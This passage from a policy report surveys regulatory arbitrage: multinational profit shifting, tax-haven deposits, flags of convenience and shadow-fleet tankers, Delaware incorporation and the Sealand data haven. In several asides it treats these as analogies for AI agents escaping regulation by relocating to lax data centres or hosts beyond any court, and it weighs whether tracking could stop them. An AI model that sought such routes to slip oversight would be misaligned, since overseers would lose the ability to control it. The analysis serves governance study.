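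shifted profit = wages paid by foreign firms × (foreign firms' profit per dollar of wages − local firms' profit per dollar of wages).

For Ireland, that makes $7.50 of every $8.

Tørsløv and colleagues estimated that multinationals shifted $616 billion in profits to tax havens in 2015. This was 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries, and about 5 percent of corporate profits worldwide. Many earlier studies relied on Orbis, a database of company accounts that has no profit figures for subsidiaries in places such as Bermuda. Orbis listed Apple's worldwide profit in 2016 as €55.3 billion, but the profits it listed for individual Apple subsidiaries totaled only €2 billion.

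The method assumes that without shifting, foreign firms in a haven would earn no more profit per dollar of wages than local ones. They might earn more because they have better equipment or face weaker competition. Tørsløv and colleagues calculated that differences in equipment and other capital could explain at most a tenth of the gap between foreign and local firms. They also compared American companies' affiliates in havens with those elsewhere. In 2015, the haven affiliates earned $3.46 per dollar of wages, against 46 cents for the others, and neither industry nor research spending explained the difference. The two groups had been equally profitable in the 1960s and 1970s. This comparison is approximate because the published data distinguish only seven haven countries or regions.

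A separate calculation gives a similar total. In 2015, havens received $649 billion more in royalties, management fees and interest than the size of their economies would predict.

### Did the data count profits twice?

American companies often own foreign businesses through a chain of other companies. Suppose an American parent owns a Luxembourg holding company that owns a German factory earning $100 million. In the main government survey of American multinationals, both affiliates report the $100 million, the factory as its own earnings and the holding company as income from an investment. A researcher who adds up the affiliates' net income finds $200 million, half of it in Luxembourg. Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, found that such investment income grew from 27 percent of affiliates' net income in 1990 to 67 percent in 2016, and that companies report a disproportionate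 amount of it in havens.

They then recalculated the economist Kimberly Clausing's well-known estimate that profit shifting cost the United States 30 to 45 percent of its corporate tax revenue in 2012. After removing the double counting, they estimated the loss at 4 to 8 percent.

Tørsløv and colleagues replied that they had used a different table from the same survey, one that leaves out income from owned companies. This answers the objection to their main measure of profit. Blouin and Robinson had also questioned an adjustment to the data. Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands report less profit by American companies than the United States does, and Tørsløv and colleagues raised those countries' figures to match. They defended this by showing that American figures agree with those of non-haven countries. But holding companies cluster in havens, so agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence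 that the American figures are right for havens.

Other sources have similar problems. Blouin and Robinson point out that one set of American tax data shows $10 billion of profit in Puerto Rico in 2016, and another shows $39 billion. In a 2023 revision, retitled *Accounting for the Profits of Multinational Enterprises*, they add that such errors distort estimates of how strongly reported profits respond to tax rates.

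### What changed after 2017

*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, provides the newest estimates by applying the profits-to-wages method to later years. It estimates that multinationals shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, or 34 percent of their foreign profits, which cost governments about 8 percent of corporate tax revenue. The share of foreign profits shifted was 4 percent in 1975, though figures before 2015 rely on the assumption that American companies always accounted for about half of all shifting.

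The share of foreign profits shifted to tax havens stopped rising around 2018, and American companies account for the whole decline since then. American companies shifted more than 50 percent of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 percent in 2023, while the figure for other companies rose from 27 to 31 percent. In December 2017 the United States had passed a law introducing a minimum tax on some of its companies' foreign income. This suggests that a country can influence companies whose parents remain under its jurisdiction without waiting for the havens to agree.

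But the same law also cut the American corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which reduced the incentive to move profit out of the United States. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the government demanding less tax, as a single enforcer demands less in the formal models when moving gets easier. Britain raised its rate over a similar period, and its estimated losses grew from 18 to 23 percent of corporate tax revenue. Gidron and colleagues warn that the link between rate changes and losses across countries is only a correlation.

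Stricter policing of internal prices seems to have achieved less. Since 2015 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has coordinated a campaign to close gaps between tax systems and enforce the arm's-length principle. Gidron and colleagues cite research finding that such enforcement mainly created more work for tax professionals.

### A tax that other countries can collect

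The global minimum tax reduces the reward for shifting profit, so it depends less on catching mispriced invoices. Fenwick, a law firm, describes it as a 15 percent minimum that applies separately in each country where a corporate group operates. It covers groups with revenue above €750 million.

Suppose the coffee chain is that large. Its haven affiliate earned €15 million and paid 5 percent tax, so the group owes a top-up of 10 percent, or €1.5 million. The rules exempt some profit in proportion to staff and equipment, but this affiliate has neither. The haven can collect the top-up through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

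A haven that refuses to take part therefore gives up revenue without saving the group any money. The group's total tax rises from €2 million to €3.5 million. The group still saves €1.5 million by sending the invoice, because the 15 percent rate is lower than France's 25 percent, but that is half what it saved before.

The revenue threshold exempts most companies, but the companies above it may account for most profit shifting. Clifford, Miethe and Semelet used German tax records, which include subsidiaries in havens, and found that shifted profits rise steeply with the size of the corporate group.

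More than 130 countries and territories agreed to the tax in 2021, and the European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying it in 2024. The United States then won an agreement in January 2026 that lets groups with an American parent opt out of the top-ups that parent countries and other countries collect. The accounting firm EY (2026) notes that these groups still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they operate, and that the full rules still apply to them for 2024 and 2025. According to RSM's *After the Side-by-Side Package* (2026), it was still unsettled in August how the American tax on foreign income should fit with other countries' minimum taxes.

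If the coffee chain had an American parent and the haven had no domestic top-up tax, France could no longer collect the missing €1.5 million. The United States might tax the affiliate's profit, but under its own rules. This exception is large because American companies shift a bigger share of their foreign profits than other companies do.

Nobody has yet measured how much the minimum tax reduces profit shifting. The estimates by Gidron and colleagues stop in 2023, and companies went through their first global filing season only in mid-2026, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *Analysis of the First Global Pillar Two Filing Season Reveals the Scale*. Some governments have already forecast their revenue from the tax. Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*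 (2026). *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

These forecasts fit Kanbur and Keen's result that a minimum tax can benefit the country that used to undercut others. But they don't show that profits are leaving havens, because a haven would collect more if the profits stayed and it taxed them at 15 percent instead of 5. Speck also raises the possibility that countries will now compete for multinationals through tax incentives.

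### Where the deposits went after 2009

Individuals who use havens often depend on secrecy as well as low tax rates. French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax office, but for a long time Swiss banks did not, so a French resident could leave a Swiss account off their tax return. In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies threatened havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, though almost a third of these treaties were with other havens.

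The treaties were weak because a tax office could ask only about a named person it already had good reason to suspect. Between 2006 and 2010 the United States made 894 requests under all its tax treaties, at a time when a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, tested whether the treaties worked anyway. They obtained confidential quarterly figures, from late 2003 to mid-2011, on how much residents of each country held in banks in 13 havens. They could compare, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed a treaty, using country pairs without a treaty to remove worldwide trends.

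A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Companies own some of these deposits and have no reason to move them in response to the treaty. If tax evaders own half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman think likely, their deposits fell by about 22 percent, so most of the hidden money did not move.

The deposits that moved seem to have gone mainly to other havens. Each extra treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with it, but not in havens that did. Deposits in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD standard, grew by 60 percent between 2007 and 2011, while deposits in Guernsey, which signed 19, fell by 15 percent. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. One of France's richest people had $160 million in undeclared Swiss accounts, and after the French-Swiss treaty a wealth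 manager recommended moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, which had no such agreement with France. The money was returned to France only after recordings of the conversation became public.

Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so it is more likely that the treaties caused the 11 percent fall. The evidence that money moved to other havens is weaker. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for changing conditions in every country and every haven, they still found a fall where treaties applied but could no longer detect a rise elsewhere.

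If deposits do move between havens, a country that signs treaties one at a time helps the havens that have not signed, and a haven has a reason to stop at 12 treaties. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favor a "big bang", in which all havens sign at once.

### Automatic exchange between many countries

An earlier European scheme, the EU's Savings Directive, covered more havens at once. From 2005, 18 havens cooperated in taxing interest paid to EU residents. A Jersey bank, for instance, later withheld 35 percent of the interest, and Jersey passed most of that money to the customer's home country without naming the customer. Johannesen and Zucman's estimates imply that the scheme reduced the affected deposits by almost a fifth. Singapore and Hong Kong stayed out of the scheme. When a country signed new treaties, its residents' deposits grew only in havens outside both the scheme and the treaties.

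Under the OECD's Common Reporting Standard, banks report foreigners' accounts every year, and their governments pass the information on without waiting for a request. Reporting began in 2017, and more than 100 jurisdictions now take part. O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019), in an OECD working paper, associated automatic exchange with a 22 percent fall in foreign-owned deposits in international financial centers. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) estimated a smaller fall, of somewhat more than a tenth, and found signs that some money had moved to the United States, which requires foreign banks to report on American customers but has not joined the standard.

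These percentages are hard to compare with Johannesen and Zucman's 11 percent because the studies cover different havens and years. It is more useful to compare the choices depositors had. In 2009, a French saver moving money out of Switzerland could choose from several large havens that had no treaty with France. Few large financial centers remain outside the standard, so one that stays out can attract money from almost everywhere.

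### What the deposit figures miss

Bank deposits are only part of the wealth people keep in havens. In Switzerland they made up about a quarter of the wealth that foreigners entrusted to banks, and shares and bonds made up the rest. The deposit figures also record the legal owner of an account rather than the person who ultimately owns the money. If a French saver holds a Swiss account through a Panamanian shell company, the statistics list the money as Panama's. Almost a quarter of all deposits in havens belonged on paper to residents of other havens.

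Johannesen and Zucman studied this money indirectly. If French savers own some of the Panamanian companies with Swiss deposits, those companies' deposits should fall when Switzerland signs a treaty with France. Their estimates imply that a treaty with a country whose residents hold a tenth of a haven's directly owned foreign deposits reduced the deposits of such companies by about 6 percent. If that country's residents also owned a tenth of the companies' deposits, more than half of the money newly covered by the treaty left. The customers who had taken the most trouble to hide their money may therefore have been the most willing to move it.

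Estimates of total hidden wealth rely on a mismatch between countries' accounts. When a French resident keeps American shares in an undeclared Swiss account, American statisticians record a foreign owner, but neither France nor Switzerland counts the shares among its residents' assets. Johannesen and Zucman cite Zucman's 2013 estimate, based on such gaps and on Swiss bank statistics, that about 8 percent of households' financial wealth worldwide was in havens. This method does not show who owns the wealth, and it leaves out houses, art and other non-financial assets.

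A fall in deposits is also ambiguous, because the owner may have declared the money, spent it or bought a house with it. To look for declarations, Johannesen and Zucman used data on how much Swiss account income European owners voluntarily reported to their tax offices. They found no sign that the treaties had increased the amount reported.

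## Ship records: foreign flags, port inspections and tankers without a valid flag

Ships are easier to follow than hidden bank deposits. A large merchant ship has a seven-digit number that stays the same when its name, owner or flag changes, and it must broadcast its position by radio. Registries, port inspectors and satellite companies also keep records. Researchers can often use these to see where a ship went after its owner left a flag with strict rules, although the records are much worse when owners falsify them.

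### One ship, one flag

No country governs the high seas, so the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a 1982 treaty, requires each ship to sail under one flag. On the high seas, only the flag state, the country that registered the ship, has jurisdiction over it, with a few exceptions such as piracy. Each country sets its own conditions for registration, but Article 91 requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, and Article 94 requires the flag state to control its ships effectively.

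The treaty does not define the link. *The Law of the Sea and the International Regulation of Shipping* (Heidar, 2026), a speech by the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, explains how the tribunal has interpreted it. In 1956, a UN commission proposed that countries could refuse to recognize a ship's nationality if the ship had no genuine link with its flag state, but governments left the proposal out of a 1958 treaty. In a case decided in 1999, Guinea argued that it could refuse to recognize the tanker *Saiga*'s registration in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines for this reason. The tribunal ruled against Guinea and held that the purpose of the link is to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively. In 2014, it confirmed that the link is not a condition for registering a ship.

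So the link gives other countries little power over a neglectful flag state. They can report a badly run ship to the flag state, which must investigate. Heidar notes that the tribunal has not yet decided what happens if a flag state is unable or unwilling to control its ships. Some legal scholars argue that other countries may then stop treating the flag as protection for the ship.

The tribunal has also limited how far a country can apply its law to foreign ships. Italy had a Panamanian tanker, the *Norstar*, arrested in a Spanish port for selling fuel to yachts on the high seas. In 2019 the tribunal held that Italy had violated the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs laws to lawful activity on the high seas, even though the ship was arrested in port. Governments therefore find it harder at sea than on land to extend their laws abroad, which is the government's countermove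 in Lancieri and colleagues' game.

Governments tried to write stricter registration rules in a 1986 UN convention, which covered ownership, management and the genuine link between a ship and its flag state. The convention needed 40 countries with a quarter of the world's tonnage to take effect, but only 15 had joined by March 2020, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency.

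### Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands

Registers that offer flags of convenience are called open registers. Panama's grew in the 1920s, when American owners used it partly to serve alcohol on passenger ships during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with the help of American businessmen led by Edward Stettinius, a former secretary of state. Both registers offered low taxes and lighter rules. Trade unions campaigned against them because owners could avoid the wages and working conditions that seafarers had won at home.

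Open registers are now the normal choice. In January 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons, those in Panama 350 million and those in the Marshall Islands 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport*, published by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. These three registers held about 45 percent of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons, or 58 percent with Singapore and Hong Kong included. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan.

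UNCTAD counts registered ships of 100 gross tons or more, but it reports ownership only for ships of 1,000 gross tons or more, because the true owners of smaller ships are not always known. These figures show how widely owners register ships outside the country where their business is based, but they are not evidence that the ships are unsafe.

### What a port can check

Under port-state control, a country can set conditions for entering its ports that apply to every foreign ship, whatever its flag. Maritime authorities coordinate their inspections through regional agreements, including the Paris agreement of 1982 for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo agreement of 1993 for Asia and the Pacific.

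When a ship arrives, the port authority checks its risk profile, which depends on the ship's age, type and past inspections, and on the records of its flag and operator. Inspectors board high-risk ships more often. They examine the ship's certificates and general condition, and look more closely if they find good reason to doubt either. If a defect makes the ship unsafe to sail, they detain it until the owner has dealt with the problem. The owner pays for the repairs and loses income during the detention. If a ship with a poorly rated flag is detained repeatedly, ports throughout the region can ban it.

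The Paris group rates flags by how often their ships are detained over three years. It has long used a detention rate of 7 percent as its benchmark, with a margin for chance. Under that formula, a flag with 1,000 inspections goes on the white list if it has 56 detentions or fewer, on the black list if it has 84 or more, and on the grey list if it falls in between. A bad rating brings more inspections for every ship under the flag, so careful owners have a reason to leave and the registry has a reason to expel its worst ships. This lets ports put pressure on a flag state without challenging its right to register ships.

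Several open registers now score well on flag state performance. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria. The International Chamber of Shipping, which produces the table, represents shipowners. Some of the criteria only record which treaties a country has ratified. Others use port-state control records, which are better evidence because the inspectors do not work for the registry.

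Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, reported that Panama was on the Paris grey list but the Tokyo white list. The ratings may differ because different ships call in the two regions, or because one group's inspectors are stricter, as federal bank examiners were in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. Panama had imposed age limits and removed ships suspected of avoiding sanctions, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 percent.

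Panama's cull shows why it is hard to judge port-state control by detention rates. A flag's rate can fall because owners repaired their ships or because the worst ships moved to another flag, and only the repairs make the sea safer. To tell the two apart, researchers have to follow individual ships after a detention, including those that stop calling at strict ports and so drop out of those ports' records.

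### The price cap and the fleet built to avoid it

Since 2022, sanctions on Russian oil have tested these controls much harder, because shipowners have had far more to gain by escaping them. A group of a dozen mutual insurers, most of them European, insured about 90 percent of ocean-going tonnage against spills and collisions. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the European Union and Australia used this dependence to limit Russia's revenue. They allowed their companies to carry, insure or finance Russian crude for buyers in other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The EU and Britain lowered this price cap in 2025.

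A seller who wanted more than the capped price needed a ship and an insurer outside the coalition. A medium-sized tanker carries roughly 800,000 barrels, so each $10 per barrel above the cap was worth about $8 million per voyage. That gain recurred with every cargo, while much of the cost of moving outside the coalition was the one-time purchase of an old tanker.

Traders acquired such tankers through companies with obscure owners, and the ships became known as the shadow fleet or dark fleet. The insurer Allianz has estimated that this fleet, including ships that carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil, has about 600 tankers, or 17 percent of the world's tanker fleet.

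The owners often escaped other rules along with the price cap. Bouyayachen recounts in *Is the Captain a Code?* that the tanker *Pablo* exploded off Malaysia in 2023 with no known insurer, which left the authorities there unsure who was liable for the damage and the cleanup. Pollman observed that laws come in bundles, which usually discourages moving. But here an owner who escaped one rule also escaped the safeguards around it, and coastal countries that had no part in the trade bore the consequences.

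### Flags that no country granted

When large registers removed suspect tankers, owners turned to smaller registers, and some to fake ones. Fraudsters set up convincing websites and sell certificates in a country's name, according to *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026), an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive. Some of these countries have no international register. Landlocked Malawi discovered a fake registry operating in its name and reported it to Interpol.

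A ship can quickly change the nationality it claims. FleetLeaks' *EU Stops Sixth Shadow Fleet Tanker Suspected of False Flag* (2026) reports that the tanker *Sun* claimed Cameroon's flag in 2026, after a shipping database had listed it under false flags of Timor-Leste and Benin in 2025. The ship, built in 2005, had an owner and manager in Turkey.

Published counts of false flags measure different things. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) gives the IMO figures. FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026) gives figures from two data companies, Kpler and Windward. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* gives the count by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research group.

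| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO | Ships of all types reported as falsely claiming a flag | 529 in April 2026, 587 in November 2026 |
| Kpler | Ships "at risk" of using a false flag | 157 in November 2025, 354 in October 2026 |
| CREA | Shadow-fleet ships that sailed under a false flag | 113 from January to September 2025 |
| Windward | Iranian-linked ships using a fake identity | 278 from August 6 to November 5, 2026 |

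The counts overlap, so adding them up would count some ships twice. The IMO's secretariat relies on reports from governments and the industry, and checks them with the data company S&P Global. Its total can therefore rise because fraud spreads or because governments look harder, and it can fall after checks. Benin first reported 33 ships falsely using its flag, and later 13, according to the Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags*. Lacking a classification society, the private body that surveys a ship's hull and machinery, is a more direct sign of danger than flying a false flag, and 356 of the 529 ships had none.

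### Boarding a ship that belongs to no country

A ship with a false flag has no nationality, so no flag state can object when another country intervenes. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the vessel is stateless. Lawyers disagree about whether statelessness alone also lets the boarding country apply its own laws to the ship.

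Many ships have been allowed to sail on after being boarded. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* for sailing without a valid flag and later released it. French forces boarded the same ship, then named *Boracay*, that September and let it leave within days. On December 1, 2026, Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it had no valid flag, after which it was free to go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. Proposals to treat unregistered AI agents like stateless ships would have the same gap, since losing legal protection does not by itself stop a ship or an agent from operating.

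Seizure is also expensive for the enforcer. British forces boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel in June 2026. In early December it was still anchored off southern England with more than 113,000 tons of Russian crude aboard, according to *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (Schuler, 2026). The government had not settled who would pay to unload it, and as of November 11 Britain had intercepted no other ship under its new boarding powers.

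Sanctions on individual ships have reached many more tankers. The British government said in November that about 200 had stopped trading or had to anchor after Britain and its partners sanctioned them. Tankers on Britain's list loaded 28 percent less oil in the year after their listing. That figure comes from comparing the same ships before and after listing, without a control group, so aging ships or changes in the oil market may have caused some of the fall. Oil may also have moved to tankers not yet on the list.

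Yet sanctioned tankers still carried 69 percent of Russia's seaborne crude exports in October 2026, according to CREA. Both figures can be true, because each listed ship may be used less while the list grows to include most of the fleet. Sanctions seem to have made the trade more expensive without stopping it.

Owners also responded to the boardings. *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (FleetLeaks, 2026) relays a Russian outlet's account of Windward data, in which no tanker with a false flag had loaded Russian oil for two months. More ships were joining Russia's own register, despite its higher costs, and sanctioned ships were sailing north around Britain. This evidence is secondhand, but owners had a clear incentive to pay for a valid flag once European navies began boarding stateless ships. Joining Russia's register makes a ship easier to identify but harder to board, and puts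 it under a government that wants the oil exported.

### Ports that do not want to inspect

Tankers are among the easiest mobile actors to track. They weigh tens of thousands of tons, satellites can photograph them, and they must dock to earn money. But European inspectors have no power over a voyage from a Russian port to a willing buyer in Asia. An enforcer can use a port to stop a ship only if it controls the port or can persuade the port's government to help. The sanctioned fleet needs only two cooperative ports per voyage and an insurer those ports will accept.

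An AI agent needs a data center somewhat as a tanker needs a port, but it would leave fewer traces on the way there, and a photograph of a data center doesn't show which programs are running inside. The shipping evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that tracking alone would stop such an agent from escaping the rules. It does suggest that an enforcer can make escape harder by controlling access to places and services that much of the market wants.

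Automation may weaken the flag state's control of its ships. Article 94 was written for ships with a qualified master on board, whom the flag state can hold to its rules. Bouyayachen argues that software and remote control centers increasingly shape decisions about how a ship is run, possibly from servers in a third country. In Bouyayachen's view, existing law would still work if the genuine link were read to mean that a flag state can audit those systems. A state that cannot audit them should be presumed to lack effective control.

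The proposal would give flag states a clearer duty, but it would not force an unwilling state to carry it out. Bouyayachen acknowledges that fully autonomous dark fleets remain rare. The *Soufia 1* had 24 people aboard, and its master cooperated with the boarding party, but the navy would have had no one to question on a ship without a crew.

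## Country studies: why some jurisdictions sell permissive rules

Panama and Liberia collect fees from ships that may never visit them, because other governments accept their right to write law for any ship on their registers. Palan's *History of tax havens* explains tax havens in much the same way. A haven uses its right to make law to attract customers who live elsewhere, and they benefit only as long as other countries respect that right. Palan's *Tax Havens and the Commercialization of State Sovereignty* (2002) traces the practice to lawyers and officials trying to fit separate national legal systems to an integrating world market, rather than to the growth of taxes and regulation after the Second World War.

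Jurisdictions developed these methods piecemeal. In the 1880s New Jersey needed money, and a New York lawyer named Dill persuaded its governor to tax companies registered there. Many companies registered in the state because its company law was unusually permissive. Delaware set out to copy New Jersey in 1898, as did the poor Swiss canton of Zug in the 1920s. In 1929 British courts held that a company registered in London but active only abroad owed no British tax. In 1934 Switzerland made it a crime to breach bank secrecy. From 1966 on, one Pacific territory after another copied the leading havens' statutes and then competed for business that often earned them very little.

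A permissive statute is easy to copy, so it is surprising that more countries don't sell one. *Overview of the Characteristics of Tax Havens* (Dharmapala 2023) counts 75 countries and territories with fewer than a million people, of which only 31 are havens.

### Small, rich and well governed

*Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compares 39 havens with 189 other countries and territories. It measures the quality of government with a World Bank index that includes corruption, political stability and the rule of law. The worldwide average is 0, and most countries score between −2.5 and 2.5.

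| Average | Tax havens | Other countries and territories |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.1 million | 33.4 million |
| Income per person | $18,510 | $9,550 |
| Quality of government | 0.73 | −0.13 |
| Share that are islands | 67% | 28% |
| Share with British legal origins | 72% | 30% |

Havens were better governed than other countries, even those with similar incomes. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the estimated probability of being a haven was 26 percent if its government was about as good as Brazil's and 61 percent if it was about as good as Portugal's. These estimates come from only 56 small countries and are only borderline statistically significant, but the evidence for the link is stronger across all countries.

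Dharmapala and Hines suggest that a low tax rate attracts little investment if investors doubt it will last. Suppose a firm would save $2 million a year for ten years by moving to a low-tax country, and moving costs $10 million. If the low rate has a 98 percent chance of surviving each year, the firm can expect to save about $18 million, so it moves. If the chance is 80 percent, the expected saving is about $7 million, so the firm stays, even though the tax rate on offer is the same.

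American companies' investments fit this explanation. Among the better-governed half of 55 countries, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 percent more American-owned assets. In the other half, tax rates had no detectable relationship with investment. Dharmapala adds that a small country may find it easier to keep its promise because it has few local companies to tax and so little political demand for a high rate.

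It is less certain that good government causes countries to become havens. Haven status has barely changed since the early 1980s, so Dharmapala and Hines could not observe countries becoming havens, and success as a haven might improve a government. Measures of bureaucratic efficiency from the early 1980s do predict later haven status, but they cover only seven havens. The definition of a haven also matters. In a master's thesis, Flystveit and Oyna used an index of financial secrecy that places more emphasis on large economies, and did not find a significant causal link between secrecy and the quality of government.

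Dharmapala also reviews a study by Sébastien Laffitte, who dated 148 haven-style legal reforms that 48 jurisdictions made in the twentieth century. Jurisdictions were more likely to adopt such laws after gaining independence and after their neighbors raised taxes. Some havens may have started by accident. Of 19 countries and territories without a corporate tax, 13 had no personal income tax either, perhaps because collecting one would have cost a small government too much.

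These findings concern governments that sell a durable legal promise. A government can also sell lax oversight, which doesn't require a reputation for keeping promises. Dharmapala and Hines cite work by Joel Slemrod that found no association between the quality of a country's government and whether international bodies listed it as a money-laundering center. An AI company with billions of dollars of equipment would want a promise that lasts, but an agent that needs only a server for a month might settle for lax oversight.

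### Delaware

An American company can incorporate in any state, even one where it has no office. Courts elsewhere generally apply that state's law to disputes between the company's shareholders and managers, but not to the rest of its business. A manufacturer that moves its legal home from Ohio to Delaware gets new rules on directors' duties, but its Ohio factory must still obey the same pollution and labor laws.

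Delaware has about a million people and is the legal home of roughly two thirds of the 500 largest American companies. No company pays more than $250,000 a year in franchise tax, but so many are incorporated there that this tax and related fees bring in roughly a quarter of the state's general revenue. In return, companies get a large body of precedent and the Court of Chancery, where judges who specialize in business disputes decide cases without a jury.

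William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that the fees led Delaware to favor managers, who largely decide where to incorporate, over shareholders. He saw a race to the bottom and proposed federal minimum standards. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued the opposite from the 1980s on. If a state's law let managers exploit shareholders, she said, investors would pay less for the shares, so managers have a reason to choose good law. She also thought Delaware's dependence on the fees made its promises believable, because the state would lose so much if companies stopped trusting it.

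Most studies found that share prices rose or stayed the same when companies moved to Delaware, which counts against Cary's claim that shareholders lose. But companies often announced other plans at the same time, so the move may not explain the gains. Romano's argument also works only for people who can protect themselves by refusing to buy the shares. People injured by a company they never dealt with don't have that protection.

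Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued in 2002 that US states were hardly competing to attract companies. Most states other than Delaware earned almost nothing from attracting them and had built no court comparable to Delaware's. Writing a permissive statute is easy, but a rival would need years to build up judges and precedents, and Delaware could respond in the meantime.

Competition has since become more visible. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion, and that June Tesla's shareholders voted to reincorporate the company in Texas. Delaware's highest court restored the package in December 2025, but Tesla had already left. Texas opened a specialist business court in 2024. Nevada, which makes it unusually hard to hold directors liable, attracted Dropbox and others. Partly because of these departures, Delaware made it harder in March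 2025 for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner. Most large companies stayed in Delaware, and the change applied to them too.

### HavenCo, a data haven on a sea platform

In 2000 a company called HavenCo began selling permissive rules from Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast (Grimmelmann 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). Roy Bates, a former pirate-radio operator, had proclaimed the platform an independent principality, but no government recognized it as a country. Two programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, wanted to turn it into a data haven, where customers could keep computers beyond the reach of their own countries' laws. They had given up on Anguilla, in the Caribbean, because pornography and gambling were illegal there and a court could shut a company down.

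HavenCo rented out space and connections for servers. It banned little beyond spam, hacking, money laundering and child pornography. Its founders predicted that yearly revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. By Lackey's later account, it had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites.

HavenCo's service was poor and expensive. Lackey estimated that it cost about ten times as much as similar hosting on land. The fiber-optic link to England depended on a company that went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. The satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time. HavenCo had advertised server rooms filled with nitrogen to keep out intruders, but the rooms never existed.

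Even with better equipment, HavenCo could have moved only its customers' data. Suppose an American company kept its email on Sealand to avoid handing it to a court. A judge could not seize the server, but could order the company's executives to produce the email and jail them if they refused. The gambling sites needed to take payments, so they had to incorporate in the countries where their customers lived, and then they usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that sovereignty "has little value without commercial support from banks, etc."

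Many potential customers also had cheaper ways to escape a rule. A site with hate speech that was illegal in Europe could use an American host, and an online casino could use a European one. Criminals could rent servers with stolen credit cards. The Tibetan government in exile, an early HavenCo client, later moved its website to a company in Arkansas.

HavenCo's last problem was its host, the Bates family. Its business plan described a breach of contract by the family as unlikely. But in 2002 the family turned down a customer who wanted to stream films from purchased DVDs, because it feared American pressure on Britain. Lackey complained that HavenCo faced more restrictions than an American internet provider. That November the family took over the company, and Lackey said it broke the agreement within days and owed him $220,000. Roy's son Michael Bates disputes his account. Lackey had no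 independent court to turn to, since HavenCo had chosen Sealand to avoid such courts. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

Grimmelmann thinks earlier writers were right to emphasize governments' power over banks and internet providers, but missed that HavenCo also depended on law to protect its own contracts. He wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011) that the company "took law itself a bit too much for granted".

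HavenCo is a single case, and much of the evidence comes from a founder who had fallen out with his partners. Some of its difficulties have since eased. A gambling site can now take cryptocurrency without a bank in each customer's country, and satellite links are far faster. But an AI agent would still need someone to supply electricity, replace broken chips and keep it running. If it rented compute from a host outside every court's jurisdiction, it would have no legal remedy if the host raised the price or kept its money.

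### Argentina's bill for non-human corporations

Other governments recognize Argentina's right to make law, unlike Sealand's. Argentina's existing law does not provide for a company without people, as El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law.

The law firm Marval summarizes the changes in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. One provision would let a company do business entirely through algorithms or AI agents, without employees, if it put the word "Automated" in its name. Another would create a company type for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members coordinate through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

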